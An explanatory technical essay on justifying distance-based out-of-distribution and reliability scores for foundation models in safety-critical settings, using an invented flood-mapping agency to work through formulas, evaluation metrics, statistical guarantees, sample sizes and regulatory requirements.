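# Justifying Distance-Based Reliability Scores for Foundation Models in Safety-Critical Use

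## What a distance-based reliability score is

A distance-based reliability score measures how far a new input is from a set of reference data, within a machine-learning model's representation of its inputs. Engineers use these scores to decide which predictions they can act on immediately and which a person should check first. Models tend to make more mistakes on inputs that differ from their training data, so a large distance is a reason for caution.

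An imaginary relief agency maps floods from satellite images. A model marks each pixel of a new image as flooded or dry, and a distance-based score determines who receives the finished map. Maps with a low score go straight to relief planners, who use them to send out boats and trucks. Maps with a high score go to an analyst, who checks them by hand. The analyst has time to check only some of the maps, and if a wrong one skips the check, planners may send a boat to a dry village or miss a flooded one. *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) proposes this division of work for a system that maps floods, burn scars and landslides.

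The agency built its model on a foundation model, which its developers train on broad data and others reuse, often unchanged, for many later tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2021) introduced the name and warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the foundation model beneath it. In the flood system, an encoder from the foundation model turns each image into an embedding, the vector of numbers that represents the image inside the model. A second network, which the agency trained on labelled floods, turns the embedding into a map. Embeddings are long; the image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses 512 numbers for each small picture. Training tends to give similar images embeddings that are close together, so the distance between two embeddings can serve as a proxy for the difference between two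 images.

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the stated reference distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from any other. The reference must be stated because the invented flood system has several candidates: the worldwide images of the pretraining data, the smaller set of labelled floods in the task-training data, and the calibration set, which is held-out data on which the agency sets its threshold. A flooded harbour may be ordinary in the pretraining data but absent from the task-training data. The system uses the pretraining data as its reference.

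A distribution shift is a difference between the reference data and the data in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes in its definition of reliability that a model keeps working when the data change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the appearance changes but the correct label stays the same, as when haze or a new sensor alters the colour of flood water. In a semantic shift, a new kind of object appears for which the model has no correct label, such as a volcanic mudflow when the model can only choose between "flooded" and "dry". Only some shifts are harmful, meaning that they raise the model's error, and haze may leave the maps as good as before.

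### From an image to a decision

The procedure has the same five steps whatever the formula.

1. Run the encoder over the reference data and keep the embeddings.
2. Summarise them. The summary may be the full list of vectors, an average for each class, or a set of clusters. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues sort their pretraining embeddings into 64 clusters and keep only the centres and the typical spread, because storing every embedding is costly and developers do not always publish them.
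3. Embed the new input and measure its distance from the summary.
4. Compare the distance with a threshold.
5. Accept the prediction if the input is close enough, and flag it for review if not.

The last two steps together form the selector, the rule that accepts or flags. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) follows the common practice of setting the selector's threshold so that about 95% of ID data is accepted. This requires no OOD examples, but it fixes only the share of ordinary inputs that the analyst must look at, for data like those used to set the threshold. It does not control how many accepted maps are wrong.

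### Four ways to measure the distance

Write $e(x)$ for the embedding of input $x$ and $\mu_c$ for the centroid, or average embedding, of class or cluster $c$.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input lies from the nearest centroid after rescaling every direction by how much the reference data vary along it. A long step in a direction where the data vary a lot counts for little. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought it to deep networks in this form:

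$$M(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the embeddings vary around their own class averages. All classes share one $\Sigma$. Strictly speaking, $M$ is a squared distance.

The k-nearest-neighbour distance does without centroids. Sun and colleagues first scale every embedding to length one, $z(x)=e(x)/\lVert e(x)\rVert$, then sort the reference vectors by their distance from the new one and take the distance to the k-th:

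$$r_k(x)=\lVert z(x)-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

Some papers use the same name for a slightly different quantity. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026), which identifies molecules from mass spectra, averages the distances to all 100 nearest neighbours.

The third formula, which the invented agency uses, takes the distance to the nearest centroid and divides it by $\bar d_c$, the average distance of that cluster's own members from their centre:

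$$u(x)=\frac{\lVert e(x)-\mu_c\rVert}{\bar d_c}$$

A score of 1 means the input lies as far out as a typical member, and a score of 3 means it lies three times as far out.

Last comes the Nearest Centroid Distance Deficit (NCDD), which Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *NCDD*, introduced with adjustable weights for images of the gut. In the version that Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues use, $d_j(x)$ is the distance to centroid $j$ divided by the spread of cluster $j$, $c$ is the nearest cluster, and $k$ is now the number of clusters:

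$$\mathrm{NCDD}(x)=\sum_{j\neq c}d_j(x)-(k-1)\,d_c(x)$$

The right-hand side equals the sum of the gaps $d_j(x)-d_c(x)$ over all the other clusters. It is large when the input clearly belongs to one cluster and small when the input lies about equally far from all of them. A low NCDD is therefore suspicious, whereas for the three distances above a high value is. Lee and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also put a minus sign in front of their distances, so that higher means more familiar. If a developer gets the sign wrong, the selector will accept the strangest inputs and flag the ordinary ones.

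The choice of formula can change which inputs the selector flags. Suppose, for example, that embeddings have two dimensions and there are eight reference points. Four form a tight cluster at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with centroid (0, 0) and an average distance of 1 from it. The other four form a loose cluster at (13, 0), (7, 0), (10, 3) and (10, −3), with centroid (10, 0) and an average distance of 3. Two new inputs, P at (0, 2) and Q at (10, 2), are each 2 units from their nearest centroid. The third formula gives P a score of 2/1 = 2 and Q a score of 2/3, or about 0.67. With a threshold of 1.5, the selector flags P and accepts Q.

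The other formulas treat the same two points differently. The neighbour distance uses k = 2 and omits the scaling to length one.

| Formula | P | Q | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid distance ÷ spread | 2.00 | 0.67 | P |
| NCDD (low is suspicious) | 1.40 | 9.53 | P |
| Mahalanobis (squared) | 1.60 | 1.60 | neither |
| 2nd-nearest-neighbour distance | 2.24 | 3.61 | Q |

The Mahalanobis distance is the same for P and Q because its single covariance matrix averages over the tight and the loose cluster. The neighbour distance is smaller for P because reference points are dense around P and sparse around Q. All four results are calculated correctly, but they use different definitions of "near", so anyone defending a selector has to defend its formula as well as the general idea of distance.

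### How to measure whether the score works

Now suppose that the agency looks back at ten maps for which it later learned the truth. It needs a definition of failure first. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues count a flood map as failed when its F1 score falls below 0.6. F1 combines two shares: how much of the area marked as flooded really was, and how much of the flooded area the map caught. The invented agency does the same. Its ten cases, in order of score, are these:

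| Case | Score | Relative to pretraining data | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | ID | good |
| 2 | 0.5 | ID | good |
| 3 | 0.6 | ID | failed |
| 4 | 0.7 | ID | good |
| 5 | 0.9 | ID | good |
| 6 | 1.1 | ID | good |
| 7 | 1.6 | OOD | good |
| 8 | 1.8 | ID | failed |
| 9 | 2.3 | OOD | good |
| 10 | 3.1 | OOD | failed |

Coverage is the share of inputs whose predictions the selector accepts. Selective risk is the failure rate among the accepted predictions. With the threshold at 1.5, the selector accepts cases 1 to 6, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 1/6, or about 17%. Without a selector, the planners would have received all ten maps, with a failure rate of 30%. If a threshold is so strict that nothing passes, selective risk is undefined, and Gogulapati rightly does not report it as zero.

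Two further rates describe how the selector treats ID and OOD inputs. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that it flags, here 1/7 because of case 8. The missed-OOD rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, here 0/3. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers the false-alarm rate to zero but raises the missed-OOD rate to 1/3 and selective risk to 25%. Papers differ on what "false positive rate" means. Sun and colleagues use it for accepted OOD inputs, whereas Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use it for flagged ID inputs.

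Unlike these numbers, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that a random detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The ten cases contain 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The score orders 20 of them correctly and gets one wrong, because ID case 8 scores above OOD case 7. AUROC is therefore 20/21, or about 0.95.

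This result looks excellent even though one accepted map in six was wrong, because the labels behind it mark outliers rather than wrong predictions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out that the same formula is used with both kinds of label, for two different tasks. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumours, labels wrong predictions and measures how often a wrong case gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. On the ten flood maps, this version, best called error AUROC, is 15/21, or only 0.71. A report of "AUROC 0.95" is of little use to the planners until they know which label the evaluators chose.

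AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, looks at failures directly. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed it as a way to judge confidence scores. Accept the least suspicious case, then the two least suspicious, and so on up to all $n$. Write down the selective risk $R_m$ after each step, and take the average:

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}R_m$$

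For the flood maps, the ten risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 1/4, 2/9 and 3/10, and their average is 0.187. Lower is better. Rejecting maps at random gives about the overall failure rate, 0.30. A perfect score, which places the three failures last, gives 0.065, the lowest possible for this model on these cases. Jürgens and colleagues rescale AURC so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random, and on their scale the flood score gets 0.52. So although the flood score separates ID from OOD almost perfectly, its ranking of failures is a little less than halfway from random to perfect.

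AURC also has limitations. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected quality of a selector whose target coverage is picked at random. The agency's coverage instead depends on how many maps the analyst can check, and a good average may hide a poor value at that level. AURC also counts every failure as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with the same sequence of right and wrong answers have the same AURC, however much their errors differ in severity. For the planners, missing a flooded town is worse than wrongly marking an empty field as flooded.

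### Unfamiliar, unsure or wrong

The gap between 0.95 and 0.71 comes from merging three questions that need separate answers. A distance-based score indicates whether the input is unfamiliar. Engineers usually judge whether the model is unsure from the spread of its output probabilities or from disagreement among several copies of the model. The planners care about whether the map is wrong, which only a comparison with the truth can settle.

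Any of these answers can conflict with any other. Case 3 might be a familiar type of river plain where the model mistook a cloud shadow for water and gave it a high probability. Case 9 might be a flash flood in a desert that the pretraining data hardly covered, but the map is good because water stands out clearly from sand. In case 5, the copies of the model might disagree about flooded rice fields even though their average is correct.

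An unfamiliar input is not necessarily out-of-distribution (OOD), since a rare scene can lie far from most of the reference data and still come from the reference distribution. An OOD input can also lie close to the reference data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can tell only cars from trucks. It may place a dog among the trucks because its training never required features that separate the two. They argue that distance methods test whether the features are far away and confidence methods test whether the model is uncertain between its known labels, but neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution.

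Paplhám and colleagues make the separation mathematical by working out the ideal score for each task. For telling OOD from ID inputs, it is the likelihood ratio, which expresses how much more probable the input is under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution:

$$s^*(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ID}}(x)}$$

The formula for the ideal OOD score doesn't include the model's prediction, so a good flood model and a useless one would have the same ideal score. The ideal score for keeping selective risk low is the expected loss of the prediction at $x$. That loss consists of an unavoidable part, such as error from a flood edge that no image of that resolution can show, and the excess error of this particular model over the best possible one. The two ideal scores agree only where the inputs that are relatively likely to be OOD are also the ones on which the model does badly.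 Paplhám and colleagues also compared fourteen uncertainty methods in practice and found that some ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another.

*SHRUG-FM* describes a working system that treats unfamiliarity, unsureness and wrongness separately. The system uses signals from the physical scene (terrain, land cover and how densely the pretraining data covered the region) and from the embedding to assess how unfamiliar an input is. It uses the task model's disagreement and uncertainty to assess how unsure the model is. A small decision tree then learns from labelled failures how to combine these signals to predict when the model is wrong. The distance is therefore one piece of evidence about failure, and the labels determine how much weight it gets.

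### Heuristics and formal guarantees

A heuristic is a rule that has a plausible reason to work, and perhaps a good record in tests, but no proof linking its value to an error rate. All four distance formulas are heuristics when a developer uses them on their own. The formulas alone don't establish that a score of 0.6 means a 5% chance of a failed map, or any other chance. Li and colleagues also call such distance measures heuristic because the best measure depends on OOD data that the designer does not have.

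A formal guarantee is a proved statement that bounds a named error rate under stated assumptions. Jürgens and colleagues use one of this form, where $R$ is the selective risk, $r^*$ is the highest risk the user will tolerate and $\delta$ is a small probability that the user chooses:

$$P(R>r^*)<\delta$$

For the flood agency, with $r^*$ at 5% and $\delta$ at 1%, the guarantee would mean that the procedure that sets the threshold has less than a 1% chance of drawing a calibration set that yields a selector whose true failure rate among accepted maps is above 5%. The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. Jürgens and colleagues require exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and deployment cases together would not change their joint distribution. Gogulapati, who uses a closely related bound, makes the stronger assumption of independent draws from a single population and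 adds that the result covers neither individual images nor arbitrary shifts. A planner with a map of one village therefore cannot read the 5% as the chance that this map is wrong.

The guarantee also applies to the selector as a whole and does not depend on the geometry of the embeddings. The proof works for any score that the developer fixes before looking at the calibration labels, including a random number. If the model fails on 30% of maps and the limit is 5%, the procedure with a random score would almost always fail to certify any threshold and would send every map to the analyst.

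## What a safety-critical use needs the score to show

A developer who tells the flood agency that a distance-based score works could mean at least five things. The weakest claim is that the score helps the analyst choose which maps to open first, and the strongest is that it is reliable enough for a planner to base a rescue on a single map.

The score of input $x$ is $s(x)$, and high values are suspicious. The selector accepts $x$ when $s(x)\le t$. As before, a map fails when its F1 score is below 0.6.

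### Five claims and the decisions they support

The weakest claim is about order. Draw one failed map and one good map at random from a stated population. The failed map gets the higher score more than half of the time:

$$P\big(s(X_{\text{failed}})>s(X_{\text{good}})\big)>\tfrac12$$

This is the same as an error AUROC above 0.5. It supports checking the highest-scoring maps first when an analyst has time to check only some. The agency's ten maps gave an AUROC of 15/21, or 0.71, but ten maps are too few to establish even that the true value is above 0.5. Three failures and seven good maps can be ordered in 120 ways, and 23 of these give an AUROC at least as high, so a random score would do at least this well 19% of the time.

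The false-alarm claim concerns ordinary inputs. The selector flags at most a share $\alpha$ of images from the in-distribution (ID) reference, here the pretraining data:

$$P_{\text{ID}}\big(s(X)>t\big)\le\alpha$$

The agency can use this to plan its staffing. If 200 ordinary images arrive each day and $\alpha$ is 5%, the analyst's queue should receive at most about ten of them per day on average.

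The missed-OOD claim covers out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and it has to name which ones. For every distribution $Q$ in a named class $\mathcal{Q}$, the selector accepts at most a share $\beta$:

$$P_Q\big(s(X)\le t\big)\le\beta\quad\text{for every }Q\in\mathcal{Q}$$

If the agency wants to keep the service running during a volcanic eruption and rely on the selector to stop images of mudflows, it needs this claim to hold for a class that includes mudflows from that volcano. A test on another volcano supports the claim only for the volcano tested, unless the developer can explain why the two are alike. A developer who promises to catch "OOD inputs" without naming a class is making the claim for every possible distribution.

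To send accepted maps straight to the planners, the agency needs a limit on selective risk:

$$P\big(\text{failure}\mid s(X)\le t\big)\le r$$

A planner who receives 100 accepted maps under a 5% limit on bad maps should expect up to five bad ones on average, without knowing which. The false-alarm and missed-OOD claims together do not establish this limit, because a model can also fail on a familiar scene, as in case 3 of the flood example.

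The strongest claim bounds the error on each input separately. Write $\ell(x)$ for the error of the map and $b$ for a function that turns a score into a bound:

$$\ell(x)\le b(s(x))\quad\text{for every }x\text{ with }s(x)\le t$$

Only this claim would justify sending a boat down a particular street based on one map. It involves no averaging, so it requires assumptions about how much the truth and the model's output can change between an input and its nearest reference data.

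A full statement of any of the three claims with a threshold usually includes a second probability, the $\delta$ of a formal guarantee, because an unlucky calibration set can yield a bad threshold. A limit that holds only on average over calibration sets gives less protection against this. The average failure rate would still be 5% if nine calibration sets in ten gave a perfect selector and the tenth gave one whose accepted maps fail half the time.

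A good AUROC on a benchmark supports only the claim about order, and only for the benchmark's population. It does not fully support that claim if the benchmark's labels mark OOD inputs instead of failures. AUROC also does not reflect how often the model fails. If a selector accepts 90% of good maps and 40% of failed ones, about 2.3% of the accepted maps are wrong in a season when the model fails on 5% of all maps, and 16% are wrong in a season when it fails on 30%. The error AUROC is the same in both seasons if the score distributions for good maps and for failed maps do not change.

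### Why an average is not enough when lives depend on it

Accepting a map removes a safeguard, because nobody checks it for errors before the boats leave. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), makes a similar distinction for AI tools in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. A tool may need no qualification (a formal check that it is fit for its purpose) if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on an output in a safety-related activity without verifying it, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By this reasoning, a selector needs much less justification if it only sorts the analyst's queue than if it lets maps bypass the analyst.

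Failures also tend to cluster. Suppose 10,000 accepted maps cover 500 districts, with 20 maps for each and a selective risk of 1%. If the 100 wrong maps are spread evenly, a planner who doubts one map can compare it with 19 others of the same district. But if all 100 come from five districts in one river delta that the training data hardly covered, every map of those districts is wrong. The selective risk is 1% in both cases. A distance-based score can miss such a cluster because it uses the same encoder as the flood model. If the encoder ignores whatever makes the delta unusual, the delta's images appear close to the training data, and the flood model lacks the information it needs to map them.

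The worst events are hard to test for because they are rare. If one flood in a thousand comes from a burst dam, a test set of 299 independent floods has a 74% chance of containing no burst dam. The agency could then report a very low selective risk without any evidence about the event that would kill the most people. Deliberately adding dam-burst floods to the test set helps, but the agency must report the results on them separately, because the test set no longer matches the mix of floods that occur in use.

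### How many cases a failure rate takes

Even without clusters or disasters, low failure rates take a lot of data. Suppose the true failure rate among accepted maps is $p$. The chance that $n$ independent accepted maps are all good is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%, the agency needs enough maps that a selector with a 1% failure rate would get through without a failure at most 5% of the time:

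$$0.99^n\le0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx298.1$$

So 299 accepted maps are enough if every one of them is good. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is three divided by the failure rate. The agency also has to collect the maps that the selector flags. At the flood selector's coverage of 60%, these add two-thirds to the total.

| Failure rate to rule out | Accepted maps needed, no failures | Total maps at 60% coverage |
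|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 499 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,992 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 49,927 |

These are minimums. If the agency decides in advance to allow one failure, the first requirement rises from 299 accepted maps to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. Even a selector with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of what the agency tolerates, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 maps without a failure. The agency must also fix the threshold before it looks at these maps, because a threshold chosen to avoid the observed failures will look better than it is.

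Independence is the condition that developers most easily overlook. Twenty maps of the same flood share the same weather, sensor and terrain, so they are worth fewer than twenty separate cases. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. With $m$ maps per flood and a correlation $\rho$ between failures within a flood, $n$ maps are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $m=20$ and $\rho=0.5$, 299 maps count as only 28. The agency would need about 3,140 accepted maps from 157 floods to match 299 independent cases.

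The same calculation applies to the missed-OOD claim. To show that the selector misses fewer than 1% of mudflow images, the agency needs 299 independent mudflow images, and the selector must flag every one. There may not be that many on record.

### What rules and standards ask for

Four sets of rules or guidance show how regulators and standards bodies deal with these difficulties. They mostly call for test evidence and monitoring, and none requires a complete mathematical proof of safety.

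The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Article 15, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can be achieved partly through backup or fail-safe plans. Sending doubtful maps to an analyst could be such a plan. Article 15 sets no numerical limit on errors, requires no proof, and prescribes no metric, so a provider could declare accuracy over all maps and leave out the failure rate of the accepted ones. Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they go on the market.

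Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems in service before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Annex III includes systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency responders, so a flood map that steers rescue boats could well be high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk. The 2026 regulation narrows that term to components whose provider-defined purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Whether the selector meets this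 definition could depend on whether its developer presents it as a way to save the analyst's time or as a way to keep wrong maps from reaching rescuers.

The word "appropriate" is imprecise. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail, and the Act presumes that systems conforming to them comply with the law. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others are still in development.

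Aviation guidance goes further towards proof. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from March 2024, asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between a model's error in development and its error in operation. One classical bound uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. With $N$ training examples, the gap $G$ stays below the following limit with probability at least $1-\delta$:

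$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

With a VC dimension of 10,000, which is small for a neural network, a million labelled images and $\delta$ at 5%, the bound allows a gap of 23 percentage points. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 1.2 billion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data. For now, it points applicants to bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity and come from a large, separate test set. The zero-failure calculation is a simple case of that approach.

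A generalisation bound also assumes that operation resembles the training data, so it offers no protection against OOD inputs. Under the concept paper, applicants should write requirements for detecting these inputs and include OOD cases in robustness tests. Developers should also monitor for drift as the operating environment changes. The paper describes formal methods as promising for robustness but currently limited to local evaluations around particular inputs. A distance-based score in an aircraft would therefore need test evidence and monitoring, while the request for a mathematical bound applies mainly to the model.

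None of this is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In June 2026, it published a further draft of the concept paper, which extends to advanced automation where the human user may not be present during the operation (EASA, 2026).

For medical devices in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends test evidence and monitoring. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), describes the documents manufacturers should submit to support a device's safety and effectiveness, and how to manage risk throughout the product's life. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), lists performance validation, risk management plans and post-market monitoring among the subjects covered.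 The guidance is non-binding and was still a draft in July 2026. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list of priorities, which it will take up as resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device's AI, and how it will validate them, before making them. These plans matter for distance-based scores because a new encoder moves every embedding, so a threshold set for the old encoder is no longer valid. The agency is still gathering opinions on devices that use generative AI, and in August 2026 it invited comments on risk assessment, evaluation before approval and monitoring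 afterwards (FDA, 2026).

For cars, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full international standard. It calls for developers to make an assurance argument, which is a structured case, supported by evidence from data, design, testing and operation, that the remaining risk from the AI's errors is acceptable. That evidence could include a proof, but the specification does not require one.

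### The dispute over proof

Some researchers think arguments of this kind are too weak for AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want AI systems in safety-critical roles to carry quantitative safety guarantees. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They object to relying on tests mainly because testers can try only some situations, and a system may behave differently in the rest.

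This objection is strong because of the sample sizes required. Butler and Finelli (1993) made the point for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Airworthiness rules for large aircraft require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure calculation, showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

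The aviation example also supports the other side. Engineers did not wait 340 years or prove whole aircraft safe. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, calls for traceable requirements, reviews and tests, with more rigour where a fault would do more harm. It does not assign code a failure rate, and certification authorities judge the evidence as a whole. Defenders of argued evidence can point to a long record of safe flight under this approach. They can also object that a proof covers only the mathematical description it starts from. To prove that no accepted map misses a flooded town, the agency would need a world model of how water, haze, terrain and sensors produce images, and an error in that model would invalidate the proof in the unusual conditions where the planners need it.

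Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this by letting the world model represent its own uncertainty, so that a guarantee can be a bound on a probability. Supporters of proof can add that tests also rest on assumptions, mainly that future inputs will resemble the test inputs, and that a developer who writes a proof at least has to state its assumptions. The aviation record is also weaker evidence for learned models than it seems. Reviewers of ordinary software can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but EASA warns that with data-driven learning it may be difficult to describe behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts.

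How much this dispute matters for a distance-based score depends on what the developer claims. Bounding the error of every single map requires a trustworthy description of floods and images, so the sceptics of proof have a strong case against that claim. A limit on selective risk can be proved with a short statistical argument that needs no such description, and existing calibration methods can supply the limit, so the developer has little reason to leave it out. The proof assumes that the calibration maps and the maps in use come from the same population, which no theorem can establish for next year's floods. The agency has to support that assumption with evidence about where, when and how it collected its maps, and keep checking it afterwards.

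## The assumptions hidden in the distance formulas

Even a proven limit on selective risk is of little use to the agency if the score ranks inputs badly. How well a distance ranks inputs depends on where familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie in the embedding space, but the formulas include only the locations of the familiar ones. Each formula therefore suits only some kinds of unfamiliar input, and a developer can work out which.

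### The best possible test

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 what the best test between two known distributions is. Write $p_{\mathrm{ID}}(z)$ for the density of ID embeddings at the point $z$, meaning their probability per unit of volume, and $p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(z)$ for the density of OOD ones. Among all tests with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the lowest missed-OOD rate belongs to the one that flags an input when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold $c$:

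$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(z)}{p_{\mathrm{ID}}(z)}>c$$

The threshold is the one that makes the false-alarm rate exactly $\alpha$. The proof is short. Let $A$ be the region that this test flags and $B$ the region that some rival flags. Wherever $A$ flags and $B$ does not, $p_{\mathrm{OOD}}-c\,p_{\mathrm{ID}}$ is positive. Wherever $B$ flags and $A$ does not, it is zero or negative. Adding up over the whole space gives

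$$P_{\mathrm{OOD}}(A)-P_{\mathrm{OOD}}(B)\;\ge\;c\,\big[P_{\mathrm{ID}}(A)-P_{\mathrm{ID}}(B)\big]\;\ge\;0$$

The last step holds because $A$ raises as many false alarms as allowed, and $B$ cannot raise more. So $A$ catches at least as many OOD inputs as $B$.

False alarms are like a budget, and the test spends it where each false alarm buys the most OOD inputs. Suppose the flood agency's embedding space has three regions of equal volume, and the OOD inputs it worries about are volcanic mudflows:

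| Region | Share of ID images | Share of mudflow images | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry plains | 89% | 19% | 0.2 |
| Muddy rivers | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Snowfields | 1% | 1% | 1 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a score that starts with the rarest ID images flags all the snowfields and catches 1% of the mudflows. The likelihood-ratio test flags a random tenth of the images in the muddy-river region and catches 8% of the mudflows. The first score would be a good choice if the OOD inputs were spread evenly over the three regions.

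This suggests a way to find the hidden assumption in any score. A score $s$ gives the best test at every threshold if the likelihood ratio rises whenever $s$ rises, which means that the OOD density has the form

$$p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(z)=p_{\mathrm{ID}}(z)\,h(s(z))$$

for some increasing function $h$. A reviewer can ask whether the OOD inputs that worry the planners are distributed in this way. Even a score that passes is the best only at separating OOD from ID inputs, which is a different task from finding wrong predictions.

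### Deriving the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance follows from two assumptions. One is that the ID embeddings of each class form a Gaussian cloud, the multidimensional version of a bell curve, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for every class. The other is that the OOD density is flat, with the same value $\kappa$ everywhere. For a single class in $d$ dimensions, the likelihood ratio is then

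$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(z)}{p_{\mathrm{ID}}(z)}=\kappa\,\sqrt{(2\pi)^d\,|\Sigma|}\;\exp\!\big(\tfrac12 M(z)\big)$$

Everything except $M(z)$ is constant, so ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by the likelihood ratio. But a flat density cannot extend over an infinite space, because its total probability would be infinite, so the derivation holds only inside the finite region where the density is flat.

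With $C$ equally common classes, the ID density is a sum over the classes, and the logarithm of the ratio becomes

$$\text{constant}-\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 M_c(z)\big)$$

where $M_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$. The formula of Lee and colleagues keeps only the nearest class. Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the full sum matches the ID density and that the nearest-class version only approximates it. The two differ by at most $\log C$. Take two classes on a line, with means −2 and 2 and variance 1. The points 0 and 4 are both 2 units from the nearest mean, so their Mahalanobis distances are equal, but the ID density at 0 is twice as high because both classes contribute to it.

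Morteza and Li define the ideal detector as one that puts a threshold on the ID density alone. By Neyman and Pearson's theorem, that detector is the best one if the OOD density is flat, so their definition already assumes a flat OOD density. Their early experiments did not always fit the theory. On a model trained on ten kinds of object, with 95% of ID images accepted, their full-sum score missed 37.2% of OOD images and the nearest-class distance missed 37.0%. An "energy" score computed from the classifier's outputs, which according to their analysis need not match the density, missed only 33.0%. With 100 kinds of object, the energy score did worse, missing 73.6% compared with 57.0% for both distance scores. In the first experiment, either the assumptions or the estimated means and covariance must have been wrong.

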